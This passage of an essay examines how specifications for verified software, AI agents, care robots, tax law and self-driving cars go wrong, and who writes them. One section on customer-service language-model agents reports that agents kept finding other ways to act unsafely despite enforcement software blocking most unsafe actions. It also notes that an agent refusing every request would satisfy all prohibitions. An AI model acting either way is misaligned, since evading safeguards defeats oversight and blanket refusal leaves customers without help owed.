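(3,329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ.

Cryspen's specification had

(3,329x + 1,664) / 2ᵈ.

The number 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down. It belongs in the formula for compressing, where the divisor is 3,329, but the specification's author evidently used it in the formula for decompressing too. For d = 1 and x = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of the standard's 0. The program used the right formula.

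Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* made the error public in February 2026. Another copy of the post, Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), gives the company's name as Cryspen. The post slightly overstates the error by saying that the two formulas disagree on every input for every relevant d. That is correct except when d is 11, where they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including zero.

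Correct code can't satisfy a wrong specification on inputs where the two differ, so trying to prove that they matched should have failed and exposed the mistake. According to Symbolic Software, nobody noticed because the build settings made F* accept the linking proof without checking it, while a status file in the repository listed the module as fully verified. No valid proof could have been finished for this code and this definition, so the post is wrong to add that a finished proof would only have shown the code correct against the wrong definition. It is worse if a developer makes the same mistake in both the code and the specification, because the proof then succeeds and nothing looks wrong until someone compares the result with the standard. This is one reason to consider separating whoever writes the specification from whoever does the proof.

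*Verification Theatre*, by Symbolic Software's founder, Kobeissi (2026), lists thirteen flaws in libcrux and a related Cryspen library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Four were in specifications or proofs. One was a false lemma that 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit. In another, the specification of encryption omitted a step and so added two polynomials written in incompatible forms.

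Kobeissi is not a neutral observer. Symbolic Software sells cryptographic audits and has released hpke-ng, a direct competitor to hpke-rs. The two companies were already on bad terms. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account and rejected its fixes, then adopted them. This doesn't change the fact that the constant was wrong, which anyone can check by hand, but it is a reason for more caution about the claim that Cryspen's assurances were a kind of theatre.

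Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, gives the company's account in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. It responds to an earlier set of findings, not to the specification errors, which were not yet public. Bhargavan writes that verified libraries can still have bugs, that only parts of libcrux are verified, and that the repository documents which parts. The library was also still in pre-release. Bhargavan adds that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code and that the company would be very interested to hear of one.

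Bhargavan also openly reports specification errors in HACL*, an earlier library with 245,000 lines of verified code that Firefox and Linux use. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change the code and proofs to match. More often, users found bugs in the small amount of unverified C code around the verified code. On this evidence, even leading experts occasionally write wrong specifications, but they can fix them.

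Much of this still holds after the later findings. The expansion code was correct, so a wrong constant in its specification doesn't by itself refute the statement that nobody had found bugs in verified code. But Bhargavan also says that all the code must pass verification again before any change is merged. Symbolic Software reports that the build skips slow proofs by default and that no automated run in the repository turns them on. If that is accurate, it matters more than the constant, which anyone could have copied wrong, because users have no way to guess that a proof listed as complete has never run. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography library, where the difference was in how the developers documented and ran their proofs.

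### Where the bugs were in three verified systems

Systematic studies are a better guide than individual scandals to where developers' specifications usually fail. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months studying IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several computers. Each came with a machine-checked proof. The researchers read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

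| Where the bug lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer joining the verified code to networks, disks and clients | 11 | A server assumed that one read from the network would return a whole request, and crashed when it got part of one |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report that an incorrect program had passed |
| Specifications | 2 | A server could carry out the same request twice and still meet its specification |
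| Logic of the protocols | 0 | |

It is impressive that no protocol bugs were found in the verified systems, because protocols that keep several copies of data consistent are notoriously hard to get right. Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol bugs among the known bugs in mature systems without proofs. Most of the 16 bugs in the verified systems came from false assumptions about the surroundings, for example that the network never loses or duplicates a message. One bug made code generated from a verified function run out of memory and crash when one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof was still valid, since the specification didn't limit memory use.

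The two specification bugs are quite different. One was in an example that came with Chapar, in which one person uploads a photo and then posts a message about it. Anyone who sees the message should also be able to see the photo. The check for this tested the message again instead of the photo, so it always passed. This was a slip, which the developers fixed.

IronFleet's developers didn't agree that theirs was a bug. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and if the request is to withdraw €50, the server should act on it only once. IronFleet's server did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the system still passed verification. The developers answered that they had known about this, that their definition of consistency didn't include preventing duplicates, and that the application using IronFleet could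 remove them itself. They added a comment to say so. Fonseca and colleagues still count it as a bug, because applications generally expect a library of this kind to prevent duplicates. Without the feature, an application that relied on the library to do this could withdraw the €50 twice, even though the proof was valid.

Three prototypes and 16 bugs are too few to give reliable proportions, as the researchers warn. But most of the problems in lean-zip and libcrux were also outside the verified code, which suggests that proofs are effective. It also means that where to stop specifying is one of the most important choices developers make, and they can make it without anyone else noticing.

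### Agent policies taken from company documents

Developers building a language-model agent for customer service can take its rules from the company's existing refund policies, compliance manuals and staff instructions. The developers, or another AI model, can translate these into formal rules that software enforces. The translation is still unreliable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language had the right meaning. Even a perfect translation reproduces the priorities that the company wrote into the original document.

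The benchmark τ-Bench has an agent handle customer service for a fictional airline or shop and gives it a company policy to follow. The airline's policy tells the agent not to offer compensation unless the customer asks for it. A formal version of that rule would be easy to write and enforce, and a proof that the agent obeyed it would be sound, but a passenger who didn't know she could ask for compensation would get none.

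A company can have good reasons for such a rule, and many of its other rules protect customers. A rule that makes the agent check someone's identity before revealing their address protects the customer at least as much as the company, and so does the rule that stopped Tom the prankster from collecting $1,000 through a payment memo. Companies also want their customers to come back. The worry is about cases where the company's interests conflict with the customer's. The company loses money when the agent wrongly pays a refund, so it has good reason to write a rule against that. But most of the loss from a wrongly refused refund falls on the customer, who has no part in writing the policy.

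Prohibitions are also easier to enforce than requirements. A program that checks each of an agent's actions before it happens can block a forbidden action, but it can't make the agent do something helpful. It can easily enforce "Never pay a refund without approval," but "Pay every valid refund" is much harder, because at any given moment the agent might still be about to pay. An agent that refused every request would obey all the prohibitions. Blocking also has limits as a safety measure. Dantas and colleagues cite one study on τ-Bench in which software stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents finished fewer than one task in twenty both safely and correctly, because they kept finding other ways to do something unsafe. They caution that most of the field's main findings, including those on enforcement, rest on only one or two studies.

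This argument rests mostly on incentives and doesn't show how often company policies put the company first. But a developer who takes it seriously can rewrite some duties to customers as prohibitions, which software can enforce. For example, "Tell passengers about compensation they are owed" becomes "Do not close the conversation until the passenger has received this information". The agent then can't end the conversation by staying silent about compensation, but someone at the airline has to be willing to add the rule.

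## When domain experts write it

The airline's developers can add a duty to tell passengers about compensation only if they know that the law grants it, and a lawyer would know that. The case for involving domain experts in writing the specification rests partly on evidence that many serious faults begin in the requirements, before anyone writes code.

In a well-known 1993 study, Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory examined software errors that engineers had found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft, including 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo that could have had serious or catastrophic effects. Lutz traced these errors from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the flaw in the work process that had made the mistake likely. According to Colyer's summary, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017),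 about half of them (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo) involved a function that was present but did the wrong thing. The main cause was that somebody had misunderstood a requirement or didn't know about it. Faults at the boundary between the software and other components came overwhelmingly from poor communication between the developers and other teams, often the systems engineers.

The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, found something similar in 34 incidents involving industrial control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* breaks them down by primary cause. Inadequate specification accounted for 44% (15 incidents), and changes after the system entered service for 20%. Design and implementation and operation and maintenance accounted for 15% each, and installation and commissioning for 6%.

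The 44% figure is uncertain, though people often cite it as if it were a constant of engineering. Even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, the true share could easily be between 29% and 61%. They probably weren't random, since HSE's *Out of control* (2003) uses case studies to show that people could have prevented obvious defects. The analysis also dates from the first edition, in 1995. The choice of a primary cause also depends on who makes it. Bowell, Cleland and Emmet (2002), in *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a plan for a successor to the HSE study, remark that an engineer and a usability expert might assess the same incident differently and both be right. Lutz's sample has a different bias, because it contains only errors that survived until late testing, and programmers tend to catch plain coding mistakes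 earlier.

More recent work supports the same conclusion, though less precisely. NASA (2023) compiled 55 serious software failures in aerospace and attributed 40% to missing code. That category includes missing requirements, but also situations nobody anticipated, which an expert might have missed too. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, add that teams building complicated systems such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements after deployment.

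None of these studies compares specifications according to who wrote them. Systems engineers at NASA knew a great deal about spacecraft, but requirements still got lost between them and the programmers. The studies therefore give more support to having experts and developers talk to each other than to having the experts write the specification.

### From a nurse's remark to a formula

Requirements elicitation means finding out what people know and need, and putting it in a form programmers can use. Suppose a care home wants a robot that watches for falls at night. An analyst interviews a nurse, who says, "If someone falls, call me."

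The analyst then goes through scenarios, because people remember exceptions more easily when they picture a particular case. If Mrs Ahmed kneels to look for a slipper, that isn't a fall. If she does fall but says she doesn't want help, the nurse says the robot should leave her alone for a while, because residents hate being fussed over.

Next, the analyst writes this down in structured English, which is ordinary language limited to a few fixed patterns:

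- Calling rule: when a resident falls, the robot calls a nurse within 30 seconds, unless the resident has declined help.
- Refusal rule: when a resident declines help, the robot does not call a nurse for ten minutes.

In temporal logic, G means "at every moment from now on" and F≤30 means "at some moment in the next 30 seconds". G≤600 means "at every moment in the next 600 seconds", and ¬ means "not". The rules become:

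- G (fall ∧ ¬declines → F≤30 call)
- G (declines → G≤600 ¬call)

A tool can now search for a sequence of events in which the robot cannot obey both rules. Here is one. Mrs Ahmed falls and says nothing, and five seconds later, before the robot has called anyone, she declines help. She wasn't declining at the moment she fell, so the calling rule still demands a call, and the refusal rule forbids it. The nurse can deal with this counterexample without reading any logic, since the analyst can tell it to her as a story. She says that a refusal should settle the matter, and the analyst revises the calling rule:

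- G (fall → F≤30 (call ∨ declines))

Now every fall must lead to a call or a refusal within 30 seconds. The tool finds another problem. Mrs Ahmed declines help, gets up, and two minutes later falls again and is unconscious. She can't decline this time, so the calling rule demands a call, but her earlier refusal has eight minutes left to run. The nurse is appalled, and the analyst makes each refusal last only until the next fall:

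- G (declines → (¬call W fall))

The W stands for "weak until", which means there is no call before her next fall, and no call at all if she never falls again.

The two rules no longer conflict, but they still don't describe what a good nurse would do. If Mrs Ahmed has hit her head but says she's fine, the nurse would still want to see her. The search for conflicts can't find this gap because neither rule mentions head injuries. It will be missed unless the analyst asks the right question or the nurse happens to think of it.

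### Catala and French benefits

Even in law, where lawyers have already written the rules down and some tax and benefits laws are nearly algorithms, somebody still has to turn the rules into code. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes how French agencies usually do this. Lawyers write a detailed specification in ordinary language, and programmers turn it into code, often without looking at the statute again. Interviews inside one large administration showed that the specification was often ambiguous, so programmers spent hours on the phone asking the lawyers what it meant. Lawyers also wrote the test cases, but tight budgets limited their number and quality.

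Catala is a programming language meant to replace this relay. A programmer writes each piece of code next to the paragraph of law it expresses, while a lawyer watches and reviews. Statutes typically give a general rule first and its exceptions later, sometimes pages later, so Catala lets code do the same.

Section 121 of the US tax code is the main example in the 2021 paper. Someone who sells a home after owning it and living in it for at least two of the last five years pays no tax on the first $250,000 of profit. For many married couples who file jointly, the limit is $500,000. A widow or widower keeps the higher limit if the couple qualified just before the death and the sale comes within two years after it.

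In the 2021 version of Catala, a length of time was always a number of days, so the code's authors had to decide how many days make up the statute's "two years". Suppose they chose 730. A woman whose husband died on 1 March 2023 sells the house on 1 March 2025 at a profit of $400,000. Because 2024 was a leap year, 731 days have passed, so the program applies the lower limit and taxes $150,000 that the statute, on its ordinary reading, exempts. A programmer working alone might choose 730 without noticing the problem, but a tax lawyer working alongside would have a fair chance of objecting.

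Four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers covered about 15% of Section 121, including its most-used exceptions. The paper extrapolates boldly from these eight hours of work, concluding that a small team could formalize the whole US tax code in a few years.

The team also encoded all of France's family benefits, which depend on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The program came to about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. Its results matched those of the official online simulator in the cases the team compared. The simulator had no option for children in the care of social services, so the team read the source code of OpenFisca, the open-source project behind it. They found that OpenFisca wrongly applied the income cap on family benefits to families with one child in France's overseas territories. OpenFisca's developers corrected this after the team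 reported it.

Merigoux and colleagues formally proved that the core of the translation from a Catala program into a more conventional one preserves the program's meaning. The theorem they first tried to prove turned out to be false, so they proved a different one. The proof leaves out some features of the language, and it concerns a model of the compiler, which the team compared with the real one by eye. Lawyers still have to judge whether the Catala code matches the statute.

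Software can help them with part of that. *CUTECat* (2024) looks for conflicts, in which two exceptions apply to the same person and nothing determines which one takes precedence. It runs the program on an example, records the conditions that determined the calculation's path, and has a solver construct another example that takes a different path. The largest program it was tried on calculates France's housing benefits. These go to more than 5.5 million recipients and cost about €18 billion a year, according to Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani's *Règles, calcul et politique* (2022).

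The work on housing benefits also showed how much the experts didn't know. *Rules, Computation and Politics* describes how researchers without access to the official system's source code wrote their own version from the text of the law and took their questions to the ministry officials who draft it. The paper identifies three kinds of choice that developers make without anyone noticing: being imprecise, simplifying the law, and making parts of it invisible. It also reports that nobody had an overview of the whole field, and that errors in the published legal texts were a normal part of the work. A programmer who asks "the lawyer" what the rule is may be asking someone who knows only one part of the law well.

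The French tax office already had 90,000 lines of income tax rules in its own programming language, and *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020) presents Mlang, a new compiler for them. Mlang's developers reconstructed how the old system worked and checked the results against the tax office's private tests. This is a sensible way to replace an ageing system without changing anyone's tax bill, but it also carries over any misreading of the law that the old rules and the tests share. The Catala team started again from the statute instead.

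The tax office was officially moving to Mlang, but Catala is still a research project, according to *package catala*, Inria's page for version 1.1.0. Publicodes, a simpler French language, has many users. It breaks a field into small rules that both experts and developers can read, such as "net salary = gross salary − contributions", and the calculators built on it run several million simulations a month.

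### Rules for care robots

No statute provides a starting point for specifying a robot that helps people get dressed, so someone has to combine what lawyers know about consent with what clinicians know about falls. Abeywickrama and colleagues use SLEEC to mean the social, legal, ethical, empathic and cultural rules that such a system should follow. Writing about emergency services, they argue that designers should build these rules in from the start.

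Researchers around the University of York have developed a small language for SLEEC rules, built on the words "when", "then" and "unless". In one example, when the user asks the robot to open the curtains, it opens them unless the user is undressed. In that case it refuses, unless the user is very distressed, in which case it opens them anyway. A developer could easily have written only the first clause, leaving out that privacy overrides the user's request and that distress overrides privacy.

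The rule also depends on measuring distress, which the language can represent as a scale from low to high. Someone has to decide where "very distressed" begins and establish what the robot's sensors can detect of it. This is again the gap between requirement and specification, and an ethicist needs an engineer's help to close it.

In 2023 Sinem Getir Yaman and colleagues presented SLEECVAL, a tool that translates such rules into a mathematical model and searches it for conflicts and redundant rules. In 2024 Nick Feng, Lina Marsso and colleagues presented a tool that also lets people enter a concern, something that must not happen, and looks for a way it could happen even if the robot obeys every rule. For Mrs Ahmed, the nurse could enter "a resident hits her head and no nurse comes", and the tool would describe a night on which she declines help and nobody comes. This improves on checking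 only for conflicts, but the nurse still has to think of the concern.

In nine case studies, teams that included lawyers, ethicists, psychologists and engineers used the 2024 tool on 233 rules and found 62 problems, about one for every four rules. So experts' rules need checking as much as developers' code does. The case studies concern the quality of the rules, so they don't show that a robot following the corrected rules treats anyone better.

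### An AI draft for experts to correct

The nurse, the lawyers and the ethicists had to spend hours with someone who could write formulas. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, previewed in December 2024 and released generally in August 2025, use a language model to write the formulas instead. A company uploads a document, such as its parental leave policy. The model extracts a list of variables, each with a description in English, and a set of logical rules that connect them. An expert, here someone from human resources, reviews the rules and tries them on test questions. When a chatbot later answers an employee, a language model translates the answer into the same variables, and a solver checks whether the answer follows from the rules.

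Suppose the policy reads "Full-time employees with at least 12 months' service can take parental leave." The obvious formula is:

full_time ∧ months ≥ 12 → eligible

A part-time employee of three years asks about leave, and the chatbot tells her she isn't eligible. The solver can neither confirm nor refute this, because the formula defines who is eligible but doesn't cover anyone else. Whoever wrote the policy may well have meant that *only* these employees can take leave. In that case the arrow should run in both directions, which makes the chatbot's answer provably correct. The English wording allows either reading, but the formula can express only one. A reviewer who clicks "accept" on the two-way arrow has excluded every part-time employee, perhaps without realizing there was a decision to make.

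The expert therefore has the most influence during the review, which is also when a busy person is most likely to skim. A good test question, such as one about a part-time employee, will expose the problem better than studying the arrow. The expert should also read the variable descriptions, because the translation of each answer depends on them. "Months of service", for example, could include or exclude unpaid leave.

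Amazon advertises verification accuracy of up to 99%. To guard against bad translations, the system can translate an answer several times and compare the results. But the solver's proof still applies only to the translated answer under the translated policy, so users have to trust that both translations are accurate and that the original policy was right.

### Where expertise runs out

Experts have never put much of what they know into words. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that nobody has explicitly codified much of the expertise in medicine, so it is hard to list what a diagnostic system should do. Similarly, driving instructors spend much of their time on special cases, and the driving test partly checks that learners interpret the rules as everyone else does. Interviews recover some of this knowledge, and counterexamples recover more, because an expert who can't state a rule can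 often tell at once that a particular outcome is wrong. But each counterexample has to come from something somebody has already written down.

Specialists also differ in the features they use to read a medical scan, and those features are partly informal. If two radiologists disagree about whether a shadow needs a biopsy, a formula has to encode one radiologist's judgment or specify what happens when they disagree. An analyst who interviews only one of them will never learn that there was a choice.

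Experts' professional interests are harder to see than a company's, because experts usually do want to help. The caseworkers who wanted most of the benefit tool's flags to be worth opening were domain experts, and their rule protected people with valid claims while also sparing the caseworkers many pointless files. The nurse who told the analyst that residents hate being fussed over may be right, but she also has to get up when the robot calls. It would be unfair to assume that her workload shaped her answer, but asking her again can't rule that out.

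Mrs Ahmed might have said something else. Perhaps she declines help because she is embarrassed and would like the robot to ask again, or perhaps she would prefer it to ring her daughter. A nurse with twenty years' experience has a good idea of what residents tend to want, which is valuable when a resident cannot speak for herself, but the nurse is still predicting what other people want. Similarly, a lawyer can say what the housing code grants a tenant, but the tenant knows which question on the form she will misunderstand.

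There is little evidence on whether experts write better specifications than developers. None of the studies described here gave both groups the same system to specify and compared the results. A team working with lawyers found a mistake in OpenFisca that the project's developers had missed, which suggests that legal expertise may help. But that team was also the second to go through the law, and new programmers reading the statute line by line might have found the mistake too. Lutz's results support closer contact between experts and developers, but they come from counting faults, not from testing whether closer contact reduced them.

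The Catala team ran a small test of whether legal training is enough to check a formal specification. They showed part of Section 121 in Catala to 18 law students in Paris who had never programmed, after planting an error by swapping a "≤" for a "≥". The students had ten minutes to read the code and another fifteen for questions. Seven then said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, but only two of those seven had spotted the error. Merigoux and colleagues found the result very encouraging for a two-hour crash course in a foreign country's tax law, and they expect lawyers who know the law in question and have some training in Catala to do better. That is plausible, but it is worrying that five students were ready to certify a rule that was wrong.

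## When regulators and standards bodies write it

The law students in Paris were checking code against a statute that gives its limits in dollars and years. Much safety law has no such figures. A legislature sets a broad duty, such as driving carefully. A government department or a standards body narrows it down, and a company turns the result into a testable rule. Usually only the company's version is precise enough for a proof, so the company can end up writing the specification even when a parliament passed the law.

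### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the Transport Secretary to write a Statement of Safety Principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without self-driving vehicles. The minister must consult organisations representing the industry, road users and the cause of road safety. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement, and until they do, the minister can't authorise any vehicle as self-driving. Later revisions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects.

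The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that the phrase comes from the law on human drivers. A court can apply it without a definition because it is judging one incident that has already happened, but a specification author has to decide in advance what the phrase requires.

The Department for Transport's June consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), contains a draft with ten principles. For example, vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, adapt to road and weather conditions, behave predictably, and avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. According to Salisbury's *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (2026), the text was still a draft when MPs debated driverless vehicles in late November.

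The Act allows a standard higher than careful and competent driving, but the department chose "equivalent to". It argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, that its choice matches international rules, and that extra requirements would delay vehicles that could prevent crashes. The last argument is serious because human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so a fleet that only matched careful drivers should still save lives that would be lost during a delay. The first argument is weak because the department admits that its call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving either.

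Some people wanted a numerical standard, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department answered that small trials can't supply enough data, that some police forces' collision records are unreliable, and that collision figures arrive only after the minister has had to decide. The arithmetic supports the point about small trials. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the rate of fatal accidents in the United States at about one per million hours of driving. Showing that a vehicle does no worse would take more than 30 million miles of driving at 30 miles an hour, and a change to the software could mean starting again.

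So the principles describe behaviour instead. Two government agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use to assess automated vehicles. This relies on an easily missed domain assumption that a driver who passes a short test can also handle situations the test didn't cover. A person who handles a roundabout sensibly will usually also know what to do about a loose horse, but software that passes the same test might not.

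The same phrase can also set different standards in different countries. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority interprets "a careful and competent driver" as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner. This standard is presumably well above what a British court expects of a motorist.

### Who answered the consultations

The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, asked whether automated vehicles should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or just safer than the average driver. Opinions were so divided that the commissions recommended leaving the choice of standard to the minister. When the government later proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against.

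The 2025 call for evidence drew 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. According to the Department for Transport's summary, respondents included 11 safety and road-user groups, 9 insurers, 7 trade bodies, 7 developers or manufacturers and 4 vehicle operators. Industry didn't dominate by number, though numbers are a poor measure of influence. No disability group responded, although under one of the principles vehicles should take particular care around disabled people. The department also commissioned six workshops with members of the public. Participants moderately supported the standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than average driving, but they often found its wording ambiguous.

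Open consultation can still bring in knowledge that officials lack. According to Salisbury, the Institute of the Motor Industry pointed out that the draft sets no competence requirements for the technicians who repair and recalibrate these vehicles. The institute is the trade's professional body, so it has an interest in mandatory qualifications, but the gap is real. If a technician refits a camera one degree out of line, the car will misplace a vehicle 100 metres ahead by about 1.7 metres, roughly half a lane. Like the lift with the worn brake, the car could then crash even though its software met its specification.

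### The UN's model drivers

A United Nations forum has also tried to define careful driving numerically. UN Regulation 157, approved in 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without a human driving. It includes two mathematical models of a competent and careful driver to help decide which crashes such a system should be able to avoid. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, describe how the modelled drivers react when another car moves into the lane ahead.

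In the first model, once the other car strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to react. The driver then brakes if the cars are less than two seconds from colliding, and reaches a deceleration of 7.6 metres per second squared within 0.6 seconds. The regulation gives no reasons for these values. Some are in a document from the Japanese carmakers' association. The second model uses graded measures of danger and can start with gentle braking.

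Olleja and colleagues ran both models through 38 real near-crashes recorded by cameras in American cars. The first model generally braked later than the human drivers had, and it crashed in three cases where they had not. The second braked much earlier than the humans, perhaps because it overreacted to small sideways movements.

The researchers picked only cases in which the human avoided a crash, but this probably made little difference to the first model's results, since the 685 events from which they drew their sample included just three crashes. A slow model driver makes the regulation's test easier, because a crash that the model can't avoid counts as unpreventable, and an automated car could have the same crash without failing. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) also criticizes the regulation for describing its traffic situations with a particular choice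 of parameters and not considering others.

In June 2026 the forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. They require performance at least as good as a competent human driver's, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), and manufacturers must demonstrate this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. A session report at GlobalAutoRegs indicates that the rules rely less on pass-or-fail criteria than on audits, monitoring and the manufacturer's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. This avoids putting a poorly chosen threshold into international law. But the manufacturer then writes the claims that its own evidence has to support, and some respondents to the British call for evidence objected to relying on safety cases without enough independent scrutiny.

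### A safe distance and the numbers in it

The driver-assistance company Mobileye went further than the regulators in its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published in 2017. They present it as an interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It formalises five common-sense rules, including "Do not hit someone from behind" and "Right-of-way is given, not taken". RSS is designed to ensure that the car never causes an accident, though the car may still be in one, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it.

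For the rule about hitting someone from behind, imagine the worst case. The car in front, travelling at speed u, suddenly brakes as hard as B. The car behind, travelling at speed v, takes ρ seconds to respond and might be accelerating at up to a in the meantime. After that it brakes at b or harder. A car that slows down at a constant rate b from speed v needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. The safe distance is therefore how far the rear car travels before it stops, minus how far the front car does:

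d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B.

If this is negative, the safe distance is zero. For illustration, suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (67 miles an hour), with ρ = 1 second, and a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared.

| Assumptions | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 103 m |
| The car responds in half a second | 79 m |
| The car itself will brake at 6 instead of 4 | 60 m |
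| The front car brakes at no more than 6 instead of 8 | 84 m |
| The front car could stop instantly | 159 m |

The speeds are measured, and the response time depends mostly on the machine. The two braking figures involve more judgement. Engineers can measure how hard the car is able to brake, but b is how hard it is committed to braking. A higher b lets the car follow more closely, but braking that hard throws its passengers forward and gives the driver behind less time to react.

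B is an assumption about how hard other drivers might brake. A low B lets more cars fit on the road. But if the developer sets B at 6 m/s² and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², then in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 44 kilometres an hour, despite having followed the rule. A very high B practically eliminates such crashes but prevents traffic from flowing normally. No measurement can determine how to trade safety against traffic flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and argue that regulation should set these parameters. They deserve credit for this, though an official number would also give a company a good defence after a crash.

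*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to prove that cars following the RSS distance rules don't collide in the direction of travel. Such a proof doesn't help anyone choose B. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

IEEE, the engineers' association, then set up a group to write a standard, IEEE 2846. Jack Weast of Intel, Mobileye's parent company, led the group, which started from RSS, according to Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS*. About 30 organisations each had one vote. Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* names Ford, Uber, Waymo, Zoox and several chipmakers among them, but nobody representing pedestrians. IEEE (2023) listed a chair from Uber, a vice chair from Waymo and a secretary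 from Zoox.

One company's model thus became the starting point for an industry standard, which the group presented to the UN forum and to American and Chinese officials. This may be innocent, since hardly anyone else knew enough to write it, and Mobileye's competitors had as many votes as Intel. According to IEEE's page on the working group, the standard lists assumptions about other road users that developers must at least consider, but it leaves out errors in perception and doesn't guarantee overall safety. A companion guide from 2024 covers ways to find values for the assumptions, which suggests that the standard doesn't fix them. The British draft has no figure for B either. Unless a regulator steps in, the developer chooses the number that Mobileye wanted regulators to set.

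### Putting the Highway Code into logic

The first British principle requires vehicles to follow the Highway Code, so someone has to make its rules precise enough for software. Researchers have been trying to do this for several countries' traffic laws. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, wrote the law for dual carriageways in temporal logic and tested the formulas on recorded traffic.

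Rule 163, on returning promptly to the left-hand lane after overtaking without cutting in, could become:

- G (overtaken → F≤10 left_lane)
- G (moving_left → gap_behind ≥ 60)

The car must return to the left-hand lane within 10 seconds and leave 60 metres to the car behind when it moves over. If the cars in that lane are 50 metres apart, it can't do both. A human driver just waits, but the specification needs an exception, and its author has to decide how long the car can stay out and whether it may move into a smaller gap. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes combining formalised rules to find conflicts like this before any car meets them.

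The choice of logic also affects what a rule requires. *TR2MTL* (2024), which uses a language model to translate traffic rules, explains that the most common temporal logic cannot state how long something may take. In that logic, a requirement to move over "promptly" becomes a requirement to move over "eventually", so a car that stayed in the right-hand lane for 40 miles before moving over would comply.

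These researchers have no authority over traffic law. A ministry can use their formulas to see what it has left unspecified, but a 10-second limit has legal force only if the ministry or a court adopts it.

### Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act

The European Union relies more formally on standards bodies. Its AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. These systems must, for example, have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and their remaining risk must be acceptable. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is drafting the standards.

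When the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it meets the duties the standard covers. The standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't use it must show compliance some other way, so the committee's text is likely to become the rule in practice.

National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, send experts to the committee and vote on the final text. Employers usually pay for the experts' time, which favours large companies and consultancies. EU law also lets European organisations that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses attend meetings and comment on drafts, but they have no vote. A charity that wants to influence a vote has to join a national delegation and spare someone for years of technical meetings.

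Faced with the benefits tool's conflicting specifications, the committee could decide which measure of fairness applies and where the threshold lies, or it could tell the agency to choose a measure, record its reasons and monitor the results. Committees agree on the second kind of text much more easily, and it is useful to auditors. But it still leaves the agency to choose between the interests of claimants and taxpayers, and the agency also gets a certificate.

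The Commission can adopt its own common specifications if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or don't adequately address fundamental rights. Companies that follow these specifications get the same presumption of conformity, and others must show that their own solution is equivalent. Officials answer to the public more directly than a committee of experts does, though they would probably have to ask many of the same experts for advice.

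The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but they weren't ready. In July 2026 an amendment postponed the high-risk duties, most of which were due that August, to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, the new date is 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The delay spares companies from complying before they know what the rules require, but the people these systems assess will wait at least 16 months longer for protection.

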